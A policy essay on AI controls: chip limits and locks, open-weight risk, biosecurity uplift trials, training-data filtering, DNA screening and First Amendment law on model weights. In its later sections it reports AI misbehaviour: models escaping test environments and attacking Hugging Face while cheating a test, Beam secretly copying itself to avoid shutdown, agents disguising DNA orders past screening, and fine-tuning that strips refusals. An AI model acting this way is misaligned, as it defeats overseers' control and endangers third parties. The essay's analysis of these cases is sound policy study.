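Slowing a chip's arithmetic would separate running a model from training one much better. When one person uses a chatbot, the chip spends most of its time reading weights from memory. A laptop that writes 17 tokens per second with a 70-billion-weight model needs only about 2.4 trillion operations per second, a small fraction of what a gaming card can do. In training, the chip uses each weight on thousands of tokens at once, so arithmetic speed matters far more. A chip with fast memory and slow arithmetic would be far too slow for serious training but would write answers nearly as quickly as before. It would, however, take longer to read a long document.

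A chip without fast arithmetic would also be hopeless for games, because graphics need it too. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, has special units for the large multiplications in AI. They perform about 165 trillion operations per second in the number format most often used for training. The card's ordinary graphics units perform about 83 trillion, and programmers can use those for training instead. So if Nvidia removed the special units, training would take roughly twice as long. At the recent pace of research, better methods would make up for that in less than nine months.

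A designer can make a chip that is good at inference and bad at training, but can't do much to slow training on a chip that is also good at graphics. Graphics chips before about 2001 carried out a fixed series of drawing steps and couldn't run a programmer's own code. Returning to that design would slow training, but games and scientific software would lose most of what they now do with these chips.

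The remaining option is to have the chip, or the software that operates it, detect training. The most obvious sign is a change in the weights, which stay fixed during inference. But a program could save the changed weights under a new name and load them as though they were a different model. Games also rewrite large blocks of memory all the time, so a detector could mistake them for training. Nvidia failed to block even a single fixed calculation this way, with full control of the chip. A better detector would need regular updates and a way to stop owners from removing it, which would make the computer the locked device that Doctorow predicted.

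Making a chip slower affects its owner very differently from building controls into it. A slower chip still runs every program, reports nothing and needs no key. In October 2023, US limits on exports to China covered Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card because it exceeded a performance threshold. Nvidia responded with a Chinese version that had about a tenth fewer processing cores and fell just below the limit. Chinese gamers got a slightly worse card, but it had no lock. The case also shows how much gaming and AI hardware overlap. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a paper from the Washington think tank IAPS, notes that some consumer cards suit demanding AI work and that export controls mostly exempt them.

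### Chips that need permission

Some proposals would build locks into AI chips. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, describes several in *How to not build AGI*. A chip could refuse to connect to any chip that isn't on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster without anyone checking what it was running. A chip could also need a new licence after a certain amount of work, so a regulator could switch a model off by not renewing the licence.

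Aguirre would begin with very large systems. He proposes limiting the speed at which a model can run to 10^20 operations per second, roughly what 100,000 H100s can do, and requiring companies to report systems that reach a hundredth of that speed. He argues that only a handful of big companies would have to cooperate, and that the chips could report how much they were used without revealing data or models.

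He concedes that as chips improve, the same limits would apply to ever smaller clusters, "or even individual GPUs". A top gaming card would have to become about 5,000 times faster to reach his reporting threshold, which would take 25 to 30 years from faster hardware alone, at the rate Sastry and colleagues reported. Better training methods are the more urgent problem, because they might force regulators to lower the threshold.

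In an online debate about AI treaties, one participant suggested that every AI chip costing more than $1,000 should run only signed code. He didn't think this would change anyone's life much, since iPhones and games consoles already work this way. Another participant replied that no law requires those locks, and that people who dislike them can buy an ordinary computer. A $1,000 threshold would include good gaming cards, so the law would remove the unlocked alternative that makes a locked console tolerable.

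Requiring signed code also means that someone has to approve each program and can refuse one for any reason, whereas a limit on speed or cluster size applies equally to every program.

### Local questions and hosted questions

Upstream controls can reduce privacy even if home computers are not restricted. If companies stop publishing weights, people who want a better model than the ones they have downloaded must use one in a data centre and send their questions to its operator.

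Alexander replies that most people's questions already go there. In February 2026 a gunman killed eight people in Canada. OpenAI then disclosed that it had banned the killer's ChatGPT account months earlier over scenarios of gun violence. About a dozen employees had debated whether to tell the police, and the company's leaders decided not to. Canada's AI minister summoned the company to discuss when it should report such users. Plan A might give people who use hosted chatbots more privacy, because it calls for "zero data retention", meaning the company doesn't store their conversations.

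The LessWrong critic thought this promise was weak. By his count, the plan allows 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide for consumer chatbots with full zero data retention, 100 million with a weaker, probabilistic version, and 100 billion with none. Much of the unprotected computing would presumably run factories and research rather than personal chats, so these figures exaggerate the problem. His other criticism, which is harder to answer, is that the plan has elaborate measures to stop countries from leaving the deal but nothing similar to stop them from dropping zero data retention.

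Another reader defended the plan, arguing that very few people run models locally and that companies in different countries would compete to offer privacy. The critic answered that open weights also let medium-sized companies keep their data on their own servers, and let small hosting firms specialise in privacy. He compared local models with strong encryption, arguing that even people who never use it benefit from being able to switch to it, and that the police can't treat its use as a sign of guilt if plenty of ordinary people use it.

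Attestation could narrow the gap between local and hosted models if data centres used it to prove to customers that their software kept no records. Doctorow would probably welcome this use, because the customer would be checking the company's machine rather than the reverse. But the customer would still depend on the chipmaker's keys and on a government that allowed the service, whereas a person running a model on a laptop can disconnect it from the internet.

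### How control could reach the home

*Introducing Plan A* acknowledges that upstream control will work only for a limited time. Once somebody can train a dangerous model on hardware that a university department might own, neither country can be sure that the other isn't hiding a few machines, and the deal stops working. Alexander writes that preventing this altogether might take "authoritarian-seeming interventions" or slower economic growth. The plan is to finish the necessary safety research before then, within a decade or two.

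Some readers think there is less time than that. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one argued that researchers would probably discover a method efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted criminal penalties for spreading such discoveries. One of the authors replied that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to them if somebody could reduce the harm. Such penalties would reduce the pressure to lock computers, but they would restrict what scientists may tell each other, which might not be gentler. A sympathetic review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, estimates that slowing AI research tenfold through a ban would take "fairly massive and intrusive AI-assisted surveillance".

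The plan creates a more immediate problem by allowing open weights until 2030. Alexander expected open-weight models to catch up within 6 to 12 months with Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, which worried the US government in 2026. Companies could then publish stronger ones until the cutoff. If one of these turned out to be dangerous, inspecting factories or redesigning chips wouldn't help, because people would already have the weights and the chips to run them. The government would have to rely on banning possession of the weights, defend against whatever the model made possible, or put controls on home computers after all.

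Governments could at least decide in advance what would justify locking people's computers. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, is unsure whether superintelligence is close. He told both sides they should agree now on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make them more willing to accept a slowdown. Plan A has a similar trigger, a doubling of consumer chip production. But that trigger is based on how many computers people have, and the case for locking them would depend on what a person could do with one.

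## Does the harm a model could do make it an exception?

Copyright may be a misleading guide to how useful an imperfect lock is. If a lock on a film stops nine copiers out of ten, the tenth can supply everybody else, and the studio loses some money. But someone who downloads an AI model to help make a weapon still has to find materials, equipment and time. A barrier that stops nine such people out of ten might therefore prevent most of the deaths they would have caused, or none if the tenth was the only one who could have succeeded.

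Doctorow's third premise is that locks don't stop the people their makers want to stop. Even if this is mostly true of AI models, it doesn't settle whether to control them, because a lock that imposes little burden is worth having if it stops even a few murderers.

### What a leaky lock is worth

The value of a control can be written as a simple product:

harm prevented = probability × harm × share of misuse stopped

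The probability is the chance that somebody uses the model to cause a disaster in a given year if there is no control. The harm is the number of deaths. The control is worth having if the harm it prevents outweighs its downsides.

The numbers below are invented. The casual misuser acts on impulse and gives up easily, while the determined one spends years on a plan.

| | Casual misuser | Determined misuser |
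|---|---|---|
| Chance of a disaster each year | 10% | 0.1% |
| Deaths if it happens | 1,000 | 10 million |
| Share of misuse the control stops | 80% | 5% |
| Expected deaths prevented each year | 80 | 500 |

The control rarely stops determined misusers, but most of its benefit comes from the times it does, because they would do so much more harm than other misusers.

Suppose the control is blocking software on 100 million home computers, and that it costs each owner $50 a year in money and trouble, or $5 billion a year in total. If a government will spend up to $10 million to save a life, preventing 580 deaths is worth $5.8 billion, slightly more than the software costs. If the software stops no determined misusers, it is worth only $0.8 billion, and the government shouldn't require it. The software is worth requiring only if it stops at least about one determined misuser in 24.

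A rule for the websites that host models might cost just $100 million. With these numbers, it would be worth having even if it stopped only casual misusers. The same danger can therefore justify an upstream control without justifying a lock on people's computers.

### What the trials found

Researchers have studied the biological danger most closely. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a real laboratory, held in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, who had little laboratory experience, had eight weeks to work alone on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. About half had only the internet. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

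Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group got somewhat further, reaching more intermediate steps and doing better on four of the five tasks. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with anything from a slight hindrance to substantial help. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

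Novices gained far more when the work was entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and that they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them. The study was smaller, with 57 participants, but the effect was large enough to be clear. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, similarly found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus.

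The usual explanation for the difference is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire only by doing. On this view, a model can tell a novice what to do but can't give them the skill to do it. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tested this by re-examining the records of Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the laboratory trial. In one task, participants had to choose the right materials before they could begin. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, of whom 12 went on to succeed. The laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials and method.

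So up to 41% of the people with a workable plan carried it out, even though they were novices. Many of the others had followed bad advice from a model. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. This is a good reason not to treat the 2025 result as reassurance about current models, but it doesn't replace repeating the trial.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience offers little security. Novices may also be the wrong people to test, because according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI, as they ask better questions and can recognise bad answers.

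### From test scores to deaths

None of these trials measured how likely anyone is to attempt an attack. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) discusses the gap between such tests and an estimate of real danger. Estimating that danger from the test results requires guesswork.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 people with good forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists how likely it was that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, either deliberately or by accident. The outbreak had to kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%. The forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group in the laboratory trial to succeed, and when they learned that only 5% had, their median estimate of the risk fell to 0.2%. They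 said they would put the risk at 0.7% if a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

An increase from 0.3% to 0.7% would mean 400 more expected deaths a year if each outbreak killed exactly 100,000 people, and 120,000 if each killed 30 million, roughly as many as Covid-19. The size of the outbreak therefore affects the answer much more than anything the trials could measure.

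*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, an essay prompted by Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in 2025, estimates that open-weight models that give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average. It assumes that such models would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like Covid-19 by somewhat more than 0.1%. A 0.1% chance of 30 million deaths averages only 30,000 deaths a year, so the higher figure must rely on a larger increase or on some worse pandemics. One reader thought 0.1% was too low. Another pointed out that terrorists have ignored many easier ways to kill large numbers of people.

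The essay argues that people most worried about an AI takeover should not campaign against releasing these models. Open weights let outside researchers study how models work and make the public more aware of what AI can do. The essay puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 30%, so even a small reduction in that risk could prevent more deaths than the releases cause. Its author wouldn't campaign for the releases either, because the deaths would be much more certain than the benefit. A reader objected that safety researchers mostly use small open models, so developers could keep the largest ones closed without losing much of the research benefit. The author expects open weights to become harmful overall once models can greatly speed up AI research or can survive and spread without human help.

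### Removing a model's refusals

*The Open-Weight Problem* describes a model's refusals as a thin layer of behaviour on top of dangerous knowledge that remains in the weights. People who don't know how to remove the layer can download a copy with it already removed. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, can undo even safeguards designed to resist tampering.

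*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites evidence that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they train it for another purpose, and that standard tests often miss the change.

MacCarthy describes a researcher who asked an open-weight Chinese model, with its safeguards removed, how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model answered, but the anecdote doesn't show that its answer would have worked. Refusals also fail on hosted models. In the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

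Another protection of hosted models is that the company can see what people ask. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases in which Anthropic found scientists using Claude for worrying biological research and blocked them. If the same people had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no company could have noticed.

### A model that never learned the subject

Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data so the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. Their software flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology. In one version, it discarded all the flagged documents, which removed about 8% of the documents from the main stage of training. In another, a small AI model checked the flagged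 documents in the final stage and put the harmless ones back. This checking took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

The filtered models did about as well as random guessing on questions related to biological weapons, and no worse than an unfiltered model on other subjects. When the researchers tried to teach them the missing material, the models still lagged behind the unfiltered one after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens. That is more than ten times as much further training as safeguards added after the original training could withstand.

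Nobody can build a computer that runs every program except one, but a developer can train a model with knowledge of most subjects and very little of one. This difference is important for Doctorow's argument because the developer does this before release, so the user's machine needs no lock or monitoring software.

Filtering has limits, however. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied with a question, and none of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood extra training combined with supplied information. The models were also small. A larger one might work out the missing facts from related subjects, and filtering out all those subjects would make it useless to biologists. In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering was effective and selective for a model that works with proteins instead of text, but that further training could sometimes undo it.

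*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* guesses that filtering or similar methods might cut the risk from amateurs to a half or a third. The share stopped in the formula would then be 50% to 67%, with almost no loss of privacy. Even if the share were only 10%, locking home computers before trying these methods would be hard to justify.

### Does only the added risk count?

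Companies that publish open-weight models often reply that a model is dangerous only if it helps people do more harm than they could with what they already have. Blocking a model saves no lives if people can download an equally helpful one for free.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies this test to Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion weights that the American company announced in November. Beam scored 61% on a benchmark about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, considers a score of 31% better than the typical expert's. Beam's score was the highest of 13 open models, but four of the others scored 60% or more. Reflection AI rated Beam's risk as "Limited", which in its system means that the model doesn't materially increase the danger compared with similar open-weight models.

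The company also ran a small trial in which twenty people with no scientific education had five hours to write a plan for recreating a historical pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. Kimi users averaged 6.6 points and Beam users 0.4, but one person's score made up about 85% of the Kimi total. Reflection AI concluded only that neither model gives novices material help. The trial had no group without AI, so it couldn't measure how much either model helped beyond what the internet offers. But since 17 of the 20 people scored zero, neither model can have helped this group much in five hours.

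The added-risk test is correct about a single decision, because a government achieves very little by banning Beam while everyone keeps Kimi K3. But each new model becomes part of the standard for judging the next. If each of ten releases increases the danger by 5%, each developer has added little, but together they have increased it by 63%. A fixed standard, such as what people can do with the internet alone, would avoid this problem. Hong and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both used one.

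AISI found that recent open-weight models were about as good at cyber-attacks as closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Even when a hosted model has the same abilities, an open model adds something for people who misuse it, because the hosted model's owner can cut them off. A developer who argued that its open model adds nothing beyond the hosted one would be leaving out this difference.

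### When a partial ban is enough

MacCarthy answers the claim that only criminals would keep a banned model by comparing it to the argument against gun laws that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have them. Many countries banned guns anyway, and he thinks the public is much safer for it. His point is that a ban can work even if some people evade it, and the record of imperfect locks on banknote copying and games consoles gives him some support.

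A gun ban helps roughly in proportion to how many people it disarms, since each gunman can kill only a limited number of people. That isn't always true if a single success would be catastrophic. Suppose ten people are trying to cause a pandemic, and each has a 1% chance of succeeding this year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 9.6%. If a ban stops half of them, that chance falls to 4.9%, so the ban still nearly halves the danger.

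If 1,000 people are trying, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99.99%, and stopping half of them reduces it only to 99.3%. The government would then be in the film studios' position, because the ban would almost certainly fail to prevent the first pandemic, though it might still prevent a second or third.

Whether MacCarthy's comparison or Doctorow's is better therefore depends on how many capable attackers there are. There are probably very few now. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* (2026) gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to use anthrax as a weapon in 1993. It had money and motivation but failed because it lacked expertise and used the wrong strain. This is also evidence that a lack of knowledge sometimes stops determined people. Better models would enable more people to make a serious attempt and improve each person's chance of success,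 so a partial ban would become less useful as the danger grew.

### When the control is also dangerous

Yudkowsky and Soares, who want to limit how many AI chips a person may own, think AI could kill everyone. With eight billion people at risk, a control that reduced the yearly chance of this by one in a million would prevent 8,000 expected deaths a year. By the earlier figures, that is worth $80 billion a year. This explains why they would rather set the limit too low than too high.

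But the same calculation would justify almost any control, unless the control can also cause a catastrophe. Some opponents of worldwide limits on chips argue that such limits could cause one. Whoever enforced them would need enough power to overcome any resistance, and would control a resource that every economy depended on. A government could use that position to make itself permanent. These critics think this is especially likely while many democracies are weakening, and some think a permanent tyranny could be worse than extinction.

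Suppose, in the invented example, that blocking software on home computers raised the yearly chance of a lasting dictatorship by one in 10,000, and that such a dictatorship would be as bad as ten million deaths. The software would then cause the equivalent of 1,000 expected deaths a year, more than the 580 it prevents. When the risk of extinction is weighed against the risk of permanent dictatorship, the result depends on two tiny probabilities that nobody can measure.

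Critics who make this argument also reject the comparison between AI chips and uranium, and not only because weights are easy to copy. Inspectors can guard the uranium that fuels a power station without monitoring how people use the electricity. An AI chip does general-purpose work directly for the user, so stopping only the dangerous work would require someone to monitor what users are doing.

The "war on general-purpose computing" argument is a strong objection to monitoring what chips run, but a weaker one to limiting how many a person can own, since enforcing a limit only requires counting them. Its supporters can still accept export restrictions and checks on large buyers, which give a government much less power. Governments should count the chance of abuse against a control and prefer controls that would be of little use to a tyrant.

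### Acting on conduct and materials

People on Doctorow's side usually propose leaving the program alone and dealing with what people do with it. JP Schnapper-Casteras, a lawyer at a venture capital firm that invests in AI, wrote in 2026 for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, that officials should "focus on conduct, not code". He compared the proposed bans on Chinese models with earlier American campaigns against encryption and Bitcoin, neither of which ended in a ban. Instead, he would have the government prosecute fraud and trade secret theft, restrict certain buyers' access to advanced chips, and choose which models its own agencies buy.

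Those measures are mainly about unfair competition. For ordinary crimes, such as using a chatbot to defraud pensioners, prosecution works about as well as it does when the criminal uses a telephone. Prosecution helps much less against mass murder, because the punishment comes too late for the victims and won't deter an attacker who expects to die. Police can arrest people for preparing an attack, but preparations on a home computer are hard to see. Attackers are easier to detect when they try to buy something.

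DNA synthesis is the clearest physical chokepoint. Many laboratories order custom DNA from specialist companies, which can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Like the new laws on 3D printers, this requires software to recognise forbidden designs. But a limited number of companies do the screening, their staff can investigate suspicious orders, and nothing has to be installed on anyone else's computer. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* suggests that much stricter screening could remove most of the early risk from amateurs. That would no longer be true once AI can help people design new weapons, because a list can't include a sequence nobody has seen.

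DNA screening has gaps. Gounder considers the current American rules on screening and risky research inadequate. Reflection AI tested whether AI agents could disguise DNA orders to get them past screening software. The best of 13 models earned 46% of the available marks, although nobody ordered any DNA and a real company might have caught the attempts. Some laboratories already have desktop machines that print short pieces of DNA. If these became common, the machines would have to do the screening themselves, as Doctorow feared.

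Physical enforcement can also be slow. In January 2026 police and the FBI searched a house in Las Vegas and found refrigerators, laboratory equipment and bottles of unknown liquids. According to *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, the house was connected to an unlicensed laboratory in Reedley, California, where officials had found thousands of vials of biological material three years earlier. Officials had known of possible links to Las Vegas since 2023 but found the house only after a separate tip. A government that misses refrigerators and laboratory equipment will probably also miss a file on a laptop, but it can find the equipment without searching everyone's computer.

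ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis that proposes nine layers of defence. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but mostly won't stop a government's weapons programme, which other countries have to deter. A lock on home computers wouldn't stop such a programme either, because a government can train or run any model on its own machines.

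### Repairing the software

For cyber-attacks, the equivalent of guarding materials is repairing the flaws that attackers use. AI can find these flaws for defenders as well as attackers. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reports that Linux kernel developers disclosed 442 vulnerabilities in three days in July, probably because people had used AI to look for them.

Open-weight models are also useful for defence, so controlling them has a drawback that the invented example didn't include. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. When Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading hosted models, their safeguards interfered because the records were full of real attack commands. It instead ran an open-weight Chinese model on its own hardware and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days.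 It also didn't have to send its private data to anyone.

Repairs protect only systems that somebody maintains. Many hospitals and factories have machines that nobody has updated for years, and these become easier to attack as more flaws become known.

| Harm | What punishing people does | Other defences | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and illegal images | Works about as well as for similar crimes | Checks by banks and websites | Offenders who are abroad or unnoticed |
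| Cyber-attacks | Reaches some attackers | Repairing flaws | Systems that nobody updates |
| A known virus made by an amateur | Usually comes too late | DNA screening, laboratory inspections, vaccines | Unscreened suppliers and desktop machines |
| A new virus, or a state's weapons programme | Very little | Deterrence and general defences against disease | Most of the danger |
| A model acting by itself | Reaches only the people running it | Repairing flaws, monitoring data centres | Copies on ordinary computers |

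### A model that acts by itself

Laws about conduct assume that a person decided to do something wrong. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, and nobody had told them to break into another company. A court can punish a careless operator, which gives other operators a reason to be careful but doesn't deter the model.

Open-weight models can misbehave in similar ways. MacCarthy mentions that Kimi K3 escaped from its test environment, though it didn't enter anyone else's system. Reflection AI ran Beam 20 times through each of 16 simulated situations that gave it a chance to weaken some control over itself. Beam never resisted being shut down or interfered with people's oversight of it. But it tried to keep running without permission in about 30% of the tests for that behavior. All of these cases came from one situation, in which Beam learned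 that it would be shut down before it could finish a job. It began copying itself to an outside computer so the copy could finish the work, and it told nobody, although its reasoning typically acknowledged that this wasn't allowed.

Reflection AI still rated the risk as limited. The tests measured what Beam would attempt in an artificial situation, and an attempt outside the tests would also have to get past real security. Beam is also too large to run on an ordinary laptop. The concern is that smaller, more capable models might later spread to computers without their owners' knowledge.

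Computer owners and the people who want controls both want to prevent this harm. A person who runs a chatbot on purpose will try to remove a lock that forbids it, but almost nobody wants a stranger's model running secretly on their laptop. The owner-controlled security chips that Doctorow favours would therefore help, even with EFF's owner override, provided the model couldn't imitate the owner's approval. They would not stop an owner who deliberately starts a dangerous model and lets it operate freely.

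## Does the law protect running a program on one's own computer?

American courts could strike down some controls on AI models, even ones that would save lives, because the First Amendment limits how governments can restrict speech. The protection depends on whether a person publishes, possesses or runs a program. The law on publishing is the most settled, because judges have accepted that programmers use code to explain ideas to each other. Courts have said much less about possessing a program or running it in private, so lawyers have to argue from cases about films, propaganda and video games.

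### Snuffle, a law course and DeCSS

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. He wrote it in source code, which people can read and which a compiler translates into object code, the ones and zeros that a processor runs. Bernstein asked the State Department whether he could publish Snuffle, and officials told him it was a munition and he needed an export licence. Posting code online counted as exporting it, because foreigners could download it. Later rules generally let people export encryption code on paper without a licence, but not the same text on a floppy disk.

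In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), two of the three Ninth Circuit judges sided with Bernstein. They found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as economists use graphs. The licensing scheme required permission before publishing, a "prior restraint" that courts presume to be unconstitutional, and it gave officials unlimited discretion with no appeal to a judge. The government argued that code is different because it can control a machine. The majority answered that expression doesn't lose its protection because it also has a practical function. But they called their decision narrow, and wrote of software in general that "much of it surely is not" expressive. The third judge thought encryption code was simply a tool, since most people who download it want to hide their messages, not read the code.

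The court withdrew the decision less than five months later, in a second *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) order, so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The rehearing never produced a ruling. Rozenshtein (2024) recounts in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the government let Bernstein post his work. Campaigners still cite the case for the slogan "code is speech", although the opinion has no legal force and made a narrower claim.

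Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to put encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. Officials told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook but might need a licence for an electronic copy. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, which it compared to a musical score that most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. The court added that judges should consider what the code does when deciding whether a restriction is justified, and that national security can outweigh the right to publish. It didn't decide whether national security outweighed that right in Junger's case. The government had just changed the export rules, so the court sent the case back to the lower court.

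The third case, *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), concerned DeCSS, a program that removes the encryption from DVDs. The Second Circuit agreed that computer code can be speech but upheld an order against posting DeCSS. The judges reasoned that a recipe does nothing until someone reads and follows it, whereas a program can run when someone who doesn't understand it clicks a mouse. They therefore treated DeCSS as partly speech and partly a tool for unlocking DVDs.

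This affected how strictly the judges reviewed the law. If a law restricts speech because of what it communicates, courts apply strict scrutiny, and the government must show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Congress had restricted DeCSS because of what it did to DVDs, so the judges applied a more lenient test. The government had to show that the law served a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and didn't burden much more speech than necessary.

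The judges also relied on how easily programs spread. Anyone who received DeCSS could pass on perfect copies, so the judges thought publishing it was closely connected to the copying of films that would follow. Doctorow concludes from the same fact that bans on programs are useless. His point could matter in court, because the Sixth Circuit wrote that a government restricting speech must show its rule will reduce the harm "in a direct and material way". A government might struggle to show this if it tried to suppress a model that a million people had already downloaded.

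### Are weights speech?

All three cases involved programs that people had written and other people could read. A model's weights come instead from billions of small automatic adjustments during training. Rozenshtein writes that anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code for a toy model, but its weights are a list of numbers that mean nothing even to an expert. He argues that weights work mainly as instructions to a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that leading researchers needed months and a lot of computing power even to begin working out what was inside one medium-sized model.

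*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) says that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms for training and inference, because engineers write and discuss them, but probably not a model's weights. (Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants strict limits on AI.) The paper compares weights to object code, which it says the Ninth Circuit refused to protect, but the judges left that question open. The Second Circuit was more generous. It asked whether instructions convey information that a human can understand, and noted that experienced programmers can read object code and that a novel written in ones and zeros would still be a novel.

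Weights do badly on that test now, but they might do better as researchers learn to interpret them. It would be odd if a ban on publishing a model became unconstitutional because somebody worked out how the model does arithmetic. Rozenshtein avoids this problem by asking what people mainly use the weights for. Most people who download weights want to run the model, though a researcher who shares them for colleagues to study is in a position more like Bernstein's.

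Rozenshtein argues that model weights are not speech just because publishing them may be the best way to explain the model. The supporting example comes from another law professor, Orin Kerr. The best way to explain a new padlock may be to hand it over and let people take it apart, but that doesn't make the padlock speech. If it did, the First Amendment would apply to everything.

The case for protection is better when it starts from the model's answers instead of its weights. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, relies on two established rights. One is the right to receive information, whatever its source. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office delivered communist propaganda from abroad only to people who asked for it in writing. That is a useful precedent for anyone who wants to run a Chinese model. The other is the right to editorial control, which the Court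 discussed in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media companies choose what to show. Barthold thinks developers make similar choices when they select training data and decide what a model should refuse. Paradis (2024) also thought *Moody* raised urgent questions about laws on language models. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argues that the First Amendment limits the government's power over both the publication and the use of open models.

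Critics reply that foreign propaganda at least has a human author. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) argue in *Intentionally Unintentional* that a model has no intentions, so its output isn't speech and nobody can have a right to receive it. Mark and Scher similarly point out that a falling tree doesn't become a speaker because somebody hears it. But they think the First Amendment probably protects text that a person uses a model to produce, since the person means to say something.

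The law professor Peter Salib takes a position between these. He argues that AI output isn't protected speech, but that courts still apply a weaker form of First Amendment review to rules about the tools people use to speak and listen, such as loudspeakers. This seems the most workable view. A ban on owning printing presses would restrict speech even though a press isn't itself a speaker, but a government can limit the volume of loudspeakers without proving that the limit is needed to save lives.

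### Having a program and using it

The Supreme Court has protected private possession most strongly inside the home. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), it held that a state couldn't punish a man for having obscene films in his house, even though it could punish people for selling them. In 1990 the Court allowed states to ban possession of child abuse images, because the trade in them harms real children. A ban on possessing a general-purpose model would fall somewhere between those cases, if a court thought model weights were similar enough to films. A narrow offence like Britain's, which covers tools made to produce child abuse images, would be easier to defend.

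Running a program is harder to describe as speech. The Second Circuit distinguished a programmer's communication with another programmer, with the program's user, and with the computer, and said that the First Amendment never protects the last. A person who runs a model is instructing a computer, but usually in order to read the answer, so the right to receive information may apply. That right would not apply if the model were breaking into a bank's network, because nobody would be reading anything the First Amendment protects.

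Rozenshtein accepts that people may have a right to use models even though weights aren't speech. He compares this to video games, which the government can't ban from sale just because the object code on the disc isn't itself expressive. He adds that most users don't need the weights, because they use models that run on a company's servers. That answer is reasonable for someone who wants help with a letter, but less satisfactory for Gladstein's dissident, who runs a model at home because a government could demand her questions from the company. Open-weight models have also become much more popular in the United States since Rozenshtein wrote in 2024.

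In *Bernstein*, the Ninth Circuit judges considered the interests of people who would use a program. They wrote that controls on encryption might affect everyone's privacy as well as cryptographers' speech, and could raise questions under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. They didn't answer those questions, and the court later withdrew the opinion. But the concern about searches is stronger for software that watches a home computer for forbidden models. If the government required such software and received its reports, it would be searching computers without a warrant, whether or not weights are speech.

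### Permission to publish

A legislature doesn't have to know whether weights are speech before it regulates them. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections anyway. *Bernstein* gives a good idea of what those could be, because the judges tested the export rules against three requirements from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship:

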